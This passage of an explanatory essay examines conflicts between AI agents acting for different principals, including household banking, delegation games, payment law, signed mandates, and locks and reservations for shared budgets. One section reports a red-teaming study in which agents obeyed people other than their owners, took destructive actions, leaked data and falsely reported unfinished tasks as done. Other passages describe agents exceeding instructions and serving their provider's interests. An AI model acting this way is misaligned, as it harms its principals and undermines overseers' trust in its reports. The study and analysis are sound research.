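Two separately built agents seem unlikely to meet this condition. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that the weights might come from the principals' explicit instructions or from exchange rates between goods, and note that neither has to be fair. Counting everything in dollars gives the agents a common unit, but $15 may mean more to Ana than to Ben.

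### What the simulations found

To test the theory, the researchers generated random delegation games with about ten possible outcomes each. They varied each of the four measures in turn from 0 to 1 and held the other three at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which the researchers attributed to coordination being easy in small games. Low collective alignment also limited the principals' payoff even when the other three measures were high.

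They repeated this with games of up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures set from 0 to 1. The pattern held, but the theorem's limit was further from the actual losses in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. The payoffs were random numbers, so the results are weak evidence of which measure matters most in a real budget dispute.

Capabilities were much harder to estimate than alignment. In tests on 100 random games of each size, the researchers assumed that an observer could see some outcomes and what they were worth to each agent and principal. That is enough to compare preferences, but to judge capability the observer must also know what else the agents could have achieved, and agents with fixed abilities may never produce those other outcomes. The researchers' method requires watching the agents alone and together, and even then gives only an upper limit.

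A finance director would run into this problem with the budget game if her records showed only early reservations, with each department getting 1 every quarter. The method estimates the upper limit on collective capability by dividing the lowest average on record by the highest. Here that is 1 divided by 1, so the records do not rule out perfect cooperation. She can ask the departments what they want, but she would probably have to test their agents to learn whether they can cooperate.

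Even knowing all four scores would not show exactly how much the principals lose. In the paper's two-car example, with individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5, the passengers' combined payoff could fall short of a possible 10 by as little as 0.875 or as much as 4.5.

The model assumes that each principal has only one agent and cannot act without it. Neither assumption fits a household well. Jesse Genet has a staff of agents, and Ben can ring the insurer himself. The agents in the model also make a single set of choices, whereas two departments meet every quarter and can respond to what the other did last time. The model is most realistic over short periods when the agents act unsupervised.

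### Deliberately stubborn agents

So far the principals have given their agents honest instructions. A principal may do better, however, by giving her agent a goal different from her own, which economists call *strategic delegation*. Sourbut and colleagues mostly set it aside, but they cite a 1985 article on it by the economist John Vickers, and the basic idea is older.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. If he negotiates in person, the seller may guess this and hold out. Suppose instead that he is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and that the seller knows this. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the agent gains from having less freedom.

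The tactic fails if the seller has already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000. No sale then takes place, even though both sides would have gained from one. This is most likely when each side commits itself before learning what the other has done.

Two departments could do the same. Suppose their agents must agree on how to split the $4,000 before either can spend any of it. If only the head of Sales tells her agent to accept nothing below $2,500, and Support knows this, Support's best option is to take $1,500. If both heads give that instruction, the agents' demands add up to $5,000 and neither department gets any money.

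Schelling's conditions are hard to meet with today's personal agents. The other side must be able to see the instruction and must believe that nobody can change it in time. Ana can rewrite her agent's instructions in a few seconds, and Ben's agent has no obvious way to check them. Schelling also pointed out that a commitment made through a third party is weak if the other side can negotiate with that third party. Ben's agent may refuse to concede, but Ana can talk to Ben directly. A secret instruction not to concede can still cause a deadlock, but it gives the other side no reason to give in.

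### When both principals do it

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when two competing firms both use this tactic. Each firm has an owner who wants profit and a manager who decides how much to produce. The owner can pay the manager partly for sales, which makes him produce more than is best for profit. The rival manager knows about this pay scheme and produces less to keep the price from collapsing, which benefits the first owner.

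Their formulas give the following results for a market where the price is $120 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs $60 to make:

| Pay schemes | Units produced | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both owners pay for profit only | 20 and 20 | $400 and $400 |
| Only the first owner also rewards sales | 30 and 15 | $450 and $225 |
| Both owners also reward sales | 24 and 24 | $288 and $288 |

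Each owner is tempted by the $450, but if both pursue it, each earns 28% less than if neither had. An owner who then went back to honest instructions while the other kept rewarding sales would be no better off, earning only $256.

But strategic delegation can also help the principals. When the firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, Fershtman and Judd found that each owner wants a less aggressive manager. A manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more too, and both owners earn more, at their customers' expense. The outcome depends on whether the other agent backs down when it faces an aggressive one or responds in kind. The effect also fades when there are many competitors, but this does not apply to a couple with only two agents.

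Principals who cannot usefully control an agent's tone can still choose which agent to use. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) treats this choice as a game. In an invented example, two parties negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both parties choose cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With two strong models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

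The first party's loss in that example is tiny, so Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a game from records of negotiations between 13 real language models. When each side chose the model that was best for itself, their combined payoff was about 0.073. A platform that recommended pairs of models, and gave discounts when both parties followed its advice, could have raised this by about 30%. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised it by 11%, but only when an older Gemini model was excluded. If that model were allowed, both sides might choose it and do worse than with no restriction. A firm could impose such a limit on its departments, but Ana and Ben would have to agree to one.

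### How people instruct agents that bargain for them

Recent experiments offer some evidence on whether tough instructions work for AI agents. In December 2025, for *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. One asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to seem nice because he would be trading with colleagues. The agents then traded the employees' belongings without further human input.

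Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but the difference was no longer significant after Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more, with the same item selling for $2.68 more on average when the stronger of two Claude models was selling it, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

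The study was small and its volunteers all came from one company, so it could have missed a modest effect. An agent in this market that met a stubborn seller could also look for a different seller. Ana's agent can deal only with Ben's, so a refusal to compromise would matter more.

In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), participants wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and who had written an agent's instructions often mattered more than the information or code it shared with others. The paper calls the ability to get an agent to pursue what one actually wants "machine fluency", and finds that it differs widely between people.

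The two findings are compatible if clear instructions help more than tough ones. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each person to find out what they wanted, which may have evened out differences in how well they write prompts. Ana and Ben would have no such interview unless their agents' makers provided one, so the partner who writes better instructions could gain an advantage without trying to.

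Neither experiment tested the tactic Schelling described, in which the other side can see an instruction and knows it is final. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether handing decisions to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

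## Who had the authority to act or cancel

Some conflicts are simple to resolve because one of the agents had no authority to do what it did. Whether this is true of the cancelled insurance payment depends on who may instruct the bank, what authority Ana and Ben each gave their agents, whether the agents stayed within it, and whether Ana or Ben had withdrawn it before their agent acted.

The bank needs the answers to work out whether it may follow an order from Ben's agent, and Ana needs them to work out whether Ben should cover the insurer's $150 fee.

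### Who may instruct the bank

In the United States, whether Ben can stop Ana's payment depends on how she pays. If she writes a cheque, section 4-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. The code is a model law that the states have adopted with small differences, and New Hampshire's version of the section appears in the New Hampshire General Court's *Customer's Right to Stop Payment; Burden of Proof of Loss*. Under the section, anyone who may draw on an account can stop a cheque drawn on it or close the account. Ben would not have to give a reason, but he would have to describe the cheque with reasonable certainty and leave the bank a reasonable time to act.

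If cheques on an account need several signatures, any one of the signatories can still stop a cheque. This also holds for companies, according to the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the section. So if a couple require two signatures to prevent rash spending, both must sign to pay a bill by cheque, but either can still stop the payment.

A different rule applies if the insurer collects a premium from the account every month. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, lets a consumer stop a preauthorised transfer by telling the bank at least three business days ahead (eCFR, *Preauthorized transfers*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, explains in its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* that a transfer is preauthorised only if it recurs at fairly regular intervals and the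 consumer doesn't have to do anything more to start it.

Ana's agent scheduled a single online payment of $640, which is neither a cheque nor a recurring debit. Ben's options depend largely on the bank's terms. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect on May 21 let each owner of a joint account give the bank instructions and make any decision about the account, as far as the account's other agreements allowed. The bank amended that part on November 24. Its summary of the main changes, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), lists no new limit on joint owners.

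The European Union's rule also covers single payments. Under Article 80 of its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payer can revoke a payment scheduled for a later date until the end of the business day before. If Ana and Ben lived in Dublin and their account let each of them act alone, Ben's agent could cancel the $640 payment until that deadline. Neither Article 80 nor Regulation E's stop-payment rule covers disagreements between account holders.

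### Why stopping is easier than paying

Each of these rules lets one person stop a payment and gives the other no way to override that decision. If both account holders have agents with full access, either agent can veto the other's payments.

Ben can veto a cheque with a stop order, which lasts six months and can be renewed, although an oral order lapses after 14 days unless he confirms it in writing. The order covers only the cheque it describes, so if Ana writes another, Ben has to stop that one too. Section 4-403 has no rule on whether she can lift his order, so the law does not stop them from repeating this.

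Regulation E makes recurring debits harder to start than to stop. The consumer must sign a written authorisation or authenticate it in a similar way, but she can stop a payment with a phone call. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers* adds that only the consumer may authorise the transfers, so a merchant, for example, cannot do it for her. A digital signature or security code can count if the process shows who the consumer is and that she agrees. It is unclear whether an agent that enters Ana's saved code would meet that standard. Ben's agent might be able to stop a payment by phone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that some banks have already noticed agents contacting their call centres.

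If the insurer tries the same debit again, the bank must keep blocking it until "the consumer" says that payments should resume. On a joint account, that could be Ana or Ben. If the bank accepts instructions from either of them, Ana's agent can lift the block and Ben's can restore it. If the bank requires the instruction to come from the person who placed the block, the debit stays blocked unless Ben changes his mind.

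Ben cannot use the three-day rule to veto a payment when only two business days remain. He also has no right under section 4-403 to stop a cashier's cheque, which the bank draws on itself after taking the money from the customer's account. Ana could buy one for the insurer, but this would reduce the balance to $1,360, as the online payment would have.

Stopping a payment also does not cancel the obligation to pay. According to the official comment on section 4-403, someone who stops a cheque can remain liable for it to a later holder who took it in good faith. In the example, the insurer will charge its $150 whether or not the bank was right to obey Ben.

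For the same reason, Ben's power over the account does not settle his obligations to Ana. They agreed that she would look after the insurance and he the account, and the $640 falls under both. If they meant her to decide which insurance bills to pay, Ben broke their agreement, even though the bank had to respect his power over the account. If they meant him to approve anything that took the balance below $1,500, she broke it first.

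### What each principal delegated

Ben told his agent to keep the balance at or above $1,500 but did not say how. The agent could have warned him, moved money from savings, asked Ana's agent to wait or cancelled the payment. Only cancelling the payment interferes with something another person set up.

People rarely spell out such conditions. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every condition the user gave but leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that her instructions implied that the ticket had to be usable. Ben could similarly argue that nobody would want an agent to avoid a $12 fee by causing a $150 one. His agent's provider could reply that the $150 came out of Ana's budget and that Ben had asked the agent to protect only his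 own.

The law of agency has long dealt with people who exceed vague instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a widely used 2006 summary of American law. Under that definition, a principal agrees that an agent will act on her behalf and under her control, with power to change her legal position, for example by making a contract.

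Desai and Riedl think it would be a mistake to apply these rules directly to AI agents, because the law controls human agents through incentives and penalties, and they see AI agents as fundamentally software. Instead, they use agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. One way is to restrict what an agent can request through an *API*, the interface through which programs send each other requests. A bank could apply this by letting a login schedule payments but not cancel those that another login created.

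The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. On that view, Ben used software to cancel the payment, so it doesn't matter whether his agent had authority to cancel. This is convenient for the bank and Ana, who have only one person to deal with, but less satisfactory for Ben if his agent did something he would have forbidden.

Agency law also has a category for *coprincipals*, two or more people who appoint the same agent for the same matter. Ana and Ben would be coprincipals if they had put one agent in charge of the account. Because they each appointed a separate agent, this category gives Ana no control over Ben's agent.

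### Who bears the loss

Suppose an agent does go beyond its mandate and spends money it should not have spent. Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled in the United States, though it differs by type of payment:

| Payment | When it counts as authorised | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a personal account | The customer gave the agent her login, even if it then exceeded her instructions | The customer |
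| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The customer, or the merchant if she successfully disputes the purchase |
| Business payment order or wire transfer | The bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |

*Apparent authority* is the authority that an outsider can reasonably infer from the principal's behaviour. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to use this right when they simply dislike what their agent chose.

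The CFPB's commentary on the case in the first row covers a person "such as a family member or co-worker" who exceeds the authority the customer gave. The customer is fully liable for the transfers until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. The definition of an unauthorised transfer, as printed in GPO (2014), also refers to "a person other than the consumer". It predates AI agents, and it is unclear whether software counts as a person. But if the agent is only a tool, the transfer is the customer's own, and she still bears the loss.

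Banks have begun to address who authorized an agent's actions in their contracts. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that under the bank's new terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, anything an AI agent submits is "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not review what agents do, even if someone has manipulated their inputs, though its liability terms remain subject to the law. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that several major US banks are making similar changes.

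Some banks restrict outside agents. Citi does not allow them to log in or make transactions. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and that it thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. At such a bank, Ana and Ben would have to make or cancel the payment themselves.

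None of these rules covers the loss in the insurance example. They apply to money that should not have left an account, but Ana's $150 fee arose because a payment she wanted was not made. Even if Ben had expressly forbidden his agent to cancel payments, the cancellation would not be an unauthorised transfer.

Ana would probably struggle to recover the fee from anyone except Ben. The bank followed an order that came through an account holder's login, and her own agent did what she asked. Ben's agent may have done something wrong, but she is not its provider's customer. Ben might have a claim against that provider, though Goodwin finds the law least settled on this point. No American statute assigns liability when an agent exceeds its authority and the user blames the company behind it. Courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what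 records exist.

### Withdrawing authority

Suppose Ben changes his mind on Monday and tells his agent to leave the insurance alone. On Tuesday the agent cancels the payment anyway, because a scheduled task still contains the old instruction.

Under the Restatement, a principal can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. But outsiders may continue to rely on the agent's apparent authority for as long as that is reasonable. Ben's message therefore ended the agent's authority between the two of them, if a message counts as notice when a scheduled task never reads it. The bank did not know about the change, so it could still follow the order.

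To withdraw the authority completely, Ben has to tell the bank as well. Faisal reports that Wells Fargo expects customers to revoke an agent's access themselves, keep evidence that they did so and produce it on request. Until the bank receives notice, the customer remains responsible for what the agent does. Goodwin advises companies that offer agent payments to let users easily narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, and to apply the change before the next transaction.

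Ana may be able to withdraw the authority of Ben's agent herself, depending on how the agent gets into the account. Under Wells Fargo's May 2026 terms, a *delegate* was a person with a separate login and limited powers. If one owner appointed a delegate, the bank treated this as an appointment by all the owners, and any owner could have the delegate removed. If the bank received conflicting instructions, it could end a delegate's access without notice, but the terms did not say which instruction it should then follow.

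An AI agent that signs in with Ben's password is not a delegate, and the bank may treat its requests as coming directly from Ben. Ana could have shut out a bookkeeper whom Ben had appointed, but she cannot do the same to Ben, who is a fellow owner, or to software that logs in as him.

A bank also has to recognise an agent before it can block only that agent. According to Mills, many banks cannot tell whether the user directed what an agent is doing, and one executive said their bank has trouble telling agents apart. Wells Fargo's new terms allow it to require customers to register their agents, which might eventually solve this. Until then, the surest way for Ben to stop his agent is to change his password, though that would lock out every other service that logs in with it.

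### Signed payment mandates

Several companies want agents to carry proof of what their users have approved. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) explains the need with the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

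Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes a chain of records to close this gap. Applied to Ana's insurance, it would work like this:

1. Ana tells her agent to pay the insurer up to $640 by the due date.
2. The agent's provider keeps her original words and converts them into limits that other companies' systems can check, such as the payee, the amount and the deadline. Ana sees these limits and approves them.
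3. The provider creates a record that ties together her account, this particular agent and this task, and signs it digitally. Anyone who receives the record can check who issued it and whether someone has altered it.
4. A reference number for the task accompanies every request the agent makes. It does not authorise anything by itself.
5. Before any money moves, the company that receives the request compares it with the signed limits. It refuses a payment of $700, even if the agent has a login that would allow one.
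6. Each company stores its decision under the same reference number, in a form that reveals later changes. Ana gets a receipt in plain language.

In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google announced in September 2025, the user signs the approval for a purchase. If she is present, the merchant signs a record of the items and the price, and then she signs it too. If the agent is to buy something later without her, she signs instructions in advance, with limits on things like price and timing, and the agent may then complete a purchase that meets them. Google calls these signed records *mandates*, but they contain only part of a mandate in the wider sense, because much of what a principal wants is never written down.

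Software can enforce limits that it can check against a transaction, such as an amount, a payee, a date or a ban on buying, but not an unstated condition, like the usable connection in Goodwin's example. It may also enforce the wrong limit if the provider converted the user's words into a limit badly, so Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request.

In a dispute, AP2's records can show which limits the user approved and what information each company received. They do not determine who bears the loss, and according to Luitel the protocol does not specify how long companies must keep them. Visa separately requires a provider that lets agents place orders to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Goodwin notes that meeting these requirements may protect the provider from Visa's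 fines, but not from a lawsuit by its customer.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would require records more widely. Agents that act for users in a limited and revocable way would generally have to record their actions in real time, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for verifying the agents' authority. Luitel criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring records that connect the user's instruction to the final outcome across all the companies involved.

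### What a mandate says about the other agent

Ana's problem is that Ben's agent cancelled the payment. A signed mandate would help her prove that she had authorised it, which nobody disputes, but would not establish whether Ben's agent was allowed to cancel it.

Ben's agent bought nothing, so no payment mandate would cover its action. For comparable proof, a bank would also need a signed record of whether Ben had authorised his agent to cancel payments that Ana had set up. If he had, Ana and Ben would each have valid proof of their instructions, but the instructions would conflict. Deciding which one prevails would still require a separate priority rule.

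Mandates do not prevent overspending from a shared account either. Suppose Ana has signed one for the $640 insurance payment and Ben has signed one for a $1,400 laptop. Each purchase is within its own limits, and the account's $2,000 would cover either one, but together they come to $2,040. A merchant that checks Ben's mandate learns that he agreed to spend $1,400, but not that Ana's agent is about to spend $640 of the same money.

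If Ben's agent could see Ana's mandate, it could rule out fraud or a duplicate bill, and might ask about instalments before cancelling anything. But Luitel wants the reference number to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task, because even a random number can be used to track someone across services. This is a reasonable protection against strangers, but it would also hide the payment's purpose from the other person on the account.

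### Authority inside a firm

A firm has more control over its agents than a couple does, because it can decide what each one may do. In February 2026 NIST published a draft concept paper on how to verify what an agent is allowed to do, trace that permission to a specific person and keep records that others can check. According to Luitel, its first phase covers only agents that operate inside organisations, which have more control over the agents and the systems they use. It leaves for later agents from untrusted outside sources, which include the kind most likely to log in to Ana and Ben's bank.

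If the two departments with $4,000 left on their shared budget line have their agents order through one purchasing account, the finance director has to ask around to learn who placed each order. Giving each agent its own identity would let her trace every order to a department head, set a separate limit for each agent, and withdraw one agent's access without affecting the other.

Identities and spending limits prevent a conflict only if each limit is set with the other in mind. If each agent had a $4,000 limit, both could prove they had authority to place their orders, and the budget would still be overspent. Limits of $2,000 each would prevent overspending, but they would also stop either department from making a $2,500 purchase, even if the other needed nothing.

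Firms may also have controls that do not apply to agents. Under Wells Fargo's May 2026 terms, a company's requirement for two signatures on cheques did not extend to electronic transfers, so any one authorised representative could make them alone. If that person's agent logs in on his behalf, the company could lose money without anyone else having seen the payment. It would also have less legal protection than Ana and Ben, because Regulation E covers consumers' accounts but not business accounts.

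### Agents that obey the wrong person

These ways of assigning authority assume that agents take orders only from their own principals. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, which describes eleven cases in detail, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. Some agents obeyed people who did not own them.

The outcomes across the eleven cases, which also include failures with other causes, were of several kinds:

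- Some agents disclosed sensitive information or gave people access they should not have had.
- Some changed files or took destructive actions on the systems they ran on.
- Some used up computing resources or made a service unavailable.
- In the most serious cases, someone other than the owner gained partial control of a system.

The researchers chose cases that demonstrated a weakness and, against the software's own security advice, let several people give instructions to each agent. The study therefore does not show how often agents obey the wrong person. It also tested one agent dealing with several people, rather than two agents acting for different people. It is relevant to the household when Ben, or his agent, sends a message to Ana's agent.

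The agent that disabled its owner's email setup asked for confirmation first, but it asked the person who had made the request, who was not its owner. Requiring an agent to get approval before a drastic step is of little use unless the agent also checks who is giving the approval. If Ana's agent receives the message "Ana wants to postpone the insurance", it should confirm this with Ana through a channel that Ben's agent cannot use.

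Agents in several cases also reported that they had finished a task when they had not, so their logs are poor evidence of who did what. In a dispute over the insurance, the bank's record of when each order arrived would be more reliable than either agent's account.

### The provider's interests

An agent can act within its authority and still put someone else's interests ahead of those of the person it acts for. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who gives it instructions and permissions, from its provider, the company that supplies the underlying model. The provider influences the agent's behaviour through training, before the owner gives it any instructions.

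If the company behind Ana's agent earned a commission whenever a customer paid an insurer in instalments, the agent might recommend the two payments of $320 for that reason. Ana would have trouble noticing, because instalments are also a sensible way to meet Ben's minimum. The agent would have stayed within its limits, and a signed mandate would show that Ana had approved the plan.

A human agent in that position would owe Ana a duty of loyalty and would have to handle the conflict of interest properly. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of these duties, and argue that developers should add them to the values they train into AI agents. This training would be harder to assess when one company supplies both Ana's agent and Ben's. The company would have two customers with different interests, and a reason to favour the one paying for the more expensive subscription.

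Banks have also raised doubts about agents' loyalties. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that a group of global banks has warned about the safety risks of shopping agents. But Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit many customers and cost the banks money, so a bank that keeps agents out is also protecting its own interests.

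Making AI providers pay for their agents' mistakes could make them more careful. A New York enforcement attorney said at a November 2026 conference that providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). This would help Ben if his agent had ignored an order not to cancel payments, but it would not help Ana if the agent had followed its instructions exactly.

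## Checking, ordering and undoing actions

Two agents can both have full authority and still have conflicting orders, as Ana's and Ben's agents do. Software can stop many such conflicts from doing damage, often without anyone deciding whose wishes matter more. It can find a clash before the agents act, make them take turns, or reverse a step that turned out badly.

### Comparing instructions in advance

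A clash checker is a program that compares a new instruction with those already in force. Barricelli and Fogli (2023), in *Routine Creation in Multi-User Contexts*, describe one they built at the University of Brescia for people who share a home and an Amazon Alexa assistant. Residents set up *routines*, each with a trigger, such as 7 a.m. on weekdays, and a list of actions, such as raising the blinds. When someone tries to save a new routine, the program compares its actions with those of the existing ones:

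1. It checks whether two actions use the same device or change the same property of a room, such as its light, noise or temperature. Playing music and turning on the TV can therefore clash even though they use different devices.
2. It checks whether the actions overlap in time. They clearly do if both start at 3 p.m., or if one person wants music from 6:50 to 7:30 and another wants the TV on at 7.
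3. If the actions have no stated length, it assumes a typical one, for example 30 minutes for music. When the TV is due to come on ten minutes after the music starts, the program reports a possible clash, and the user can ignore it or change the routine.

If the clash is certain, the program keeps only one of the two routines, which it chooses by priority rules.

A family of three and a group of four housemates tried an early version of the program. They all completed their tasks and liked it, but a test this small shows little more than that people can use it. The program also covers only routines with a set time. If an event such as someone opening the front door triggers a routine, there may be no way to know about an overlap until it happens.

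This is also a single assistant that stores everyone's routines. Ana's and Ben's agents would both have to send their instructions to the same checker. If they did, it could predict their loop by asking whether the effect of each instruction sets off the other:

- Ana's agent acts when no insurance payment is scheduled. Its action would take the balance to $1,360, which sets off Ben's agent.
- Ben's agent acts when a scheduled payment would take the balance below $1,500. Its action leaves no payment scheduled, which sets off Ana's agent.

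Each instruction triggers the other, so the agents can loop forever. The checker also needs the account balance, because Ben's agent would not act if the account held enough money.

Comparing instructions two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose three agents each plan to spend $800 from an account that holds $2,000. The account covers any two of the payments, but all three come to $2,400. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that checking groups of any fixed size can miss a contradiction that appears only when all the constraints apply together.

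### Rehearsing on a simulated copy

To catch the emergent conflicts that such a checker would miss, Janz and colleagues recommend testing the combined actions on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network, and carrying out only those that cause no problems there.

A household could use something much simpler, such as a program that simulates the bank balance day by day. Take the holiday that one agent paid for before the savings arrived. Suppose the account holds $2,000 on Monday and $1,000 arrives from savings on Wednesday. On Monday the agent pays $1,800 for the holiday, and a $400 bill is due. The simulation shows the account $200 overdrawn on Monday night. Adding everything up would miss this, because the final balance is $800.

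Janz and colleagues point out that digital twins vary in how closely they match the real network, so operators have to establish case by case how far to trust a rehearsal on one. The rehearsal must also finish before the decision is due. Janz and colleagues want a check after the real action and, if something has gone wrong, a return to the last working settings and an alert to a human operator.

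For Ana and Ben, the bank could supply the balance and scheduled payments, but it does not know what either agent is about to buy. The agents would have to share their plans with whoever runs the simulation, and the simulation would still not include a purchase that Ana makes herself in a shop.

### The race for the last $4,000

In the company example, things go wrong because of timing. Suppose Sales and Support each want something that costs $2,500, and their agents check the shared budget line at almost the same moment.

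| Time | Sales' agent | Support's agent | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads $4,000 and approves its order | | $4,000 |
| 10:01 | | Reads $4,000 and approves its order | $4,000 |
| 10:02 | Places the order | | $1,500 |
| 10:03 | | Places the order | −$1,000 |

Both checks were correct when the agents made them, but the departments have overspent by $1,000. Programmers call this a *race*, because the result depends on the timing of the steps. Making the agents more careful would not prevent it. Heng shows that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending.

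Showing everyone the running total may not help much either. Heng tested teams of three agents that were limited to 20 commands between them. Unlike the agents of Sales and Support, these agents served one goal. All five ordinary teams exceeded the limit, as did four of the five that could see the current count. When the software refused the 21st command, none of the five teams exceeded the limit, and on average they got no less of their task done. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the large difference suggests that the purchasing system should enforce the $4,000 limit itself instead of relying on the agents to respect it.

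### Locks

A *lock* gives one agent sole use of a shared resource until it finishes. Sales' agent locks the budget line, reads $4,000, places its order and releases the lock. Support's agent has to wait, then reads $1,500, which is too little for its purchase.

Locks make other agents wait. A bank's database may hold a lock for a few thousandths of a second, but an AI agent can hold one for minutes while it compares suppliers. Locks can also cause a *deadlock*, in which each agent waits for something the other holds. Sales' agent might lock the budget and then need the delivery calendar, while Support's agent has locked the calendar and needs the budget. Neither can continue until something forces one of them to release its lock.

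*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems on ten sets of tasks in which AI agents changed the same systems. With no coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. With standard database locking, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after another.

An agent could hold the lock for less time by comparing suppliers first and locking the budget only to check the balance and place the order. This works for a single purchase with a known price. It is harder if the agent's choice of supplier depends on how much money is left.

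### Reservations

A *reservation* is a temporary hold on part of a resource. Sales' agent reserves $2,500 for 30 minutes. Support's agent can keep working, but only $1,500 is available to it. If Sales' agent pays $2,300, the other $200 returns to the budget. If it crashes or changes its plan, the hold expires and all $2,500 becomes available again.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, distinguishes an advance check, which holds nothing, from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum an action might use and later settles the actual amount. The agents in the race only checked whether there was enough money.

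The main danger is hoarding, because an agent that does not know the final price has a reason to reserve too much. *Token Budgets* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which three AI tasks shared a budget of 60 units. Each needed only 1 unit but asked to reserve 31, so only one reservation would fit. An expiry time limits the harm from a forgotten reservation, but not from an agent that keeps renewing. In the budget game, such early reservations left both departments worse off. A firm could limit how much each department may reserve at once, or charge for reservations it does not use.

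The expiry time is also hard to choose. A long hold leaves money idle, but if the hold is too short, it may lapse before an order arrives, and Support's agent may spend the money in the meantime. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deals with late and repeated orders by tying each reservation to one action, one recipient and a maximum charge. Each reservation also carries a unique key, so that a repeated message does not count as a second purchase. A gateway verifies a signed permit before it first accepts the order. When nobody knows whether an action went through, *Agent libOS* charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement. This protects the budget but may charge a department for money it never spent.

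### Version checks

A *version check* detects whether the budget has changed since an agent read it, so neither agent has to hold anything in advance. The budget line has a version number that goes up with every change. Suppose both agents read $4,000 and version 41. Sales' order goes through and raises the version to 42. When Support's order arrives still marked 41, the system refuses it, and the agent has to read the budget again. The system must compare the numbers and record the order in a single step, or another order could go through in between.

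This works well if clashes are rare, but if they are common, agents keep having to start again. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the standard form of this method discarded an agent's work an average of 0.95 times per trial. It was slower than having the agents work one after another and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that an AI model reads and writes. Even a $12 order for pens would change the version number and force an agent with a $500 order to try again.

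An agent must also record everything it relied on. Heng points out that this may include a price quote it read several steps earlier, not just the balance it checked at the end. If the supplier has since raised the price, checking only the budget would let through an order the department can no longer afford.

Agents that only pass on information can escape the check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested a related method with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 3 of 100 sessions on one task, an agent read a support ticket and passed it on just before another agent updated it. The system had nothing to check because the first agent hadn't changed anything. The paper recommends locks where wasting a step by an AI model is worse than missing a chance to run agents in parallel.

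### Warning agents instead of stopping them

Lyu and colleagues propose that the system warn an agent when information it has read changes, and let the agent decide which steps to redo. For example, an agent that has prepared a long order using an old delivery address may need to correct only the address.

Warnings alone can create a new loop. In one example, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 8, each agent writes 4. Each then receives a warning that the other number has changed, corrects its own to 2, and sets off another warning, so they never finish.

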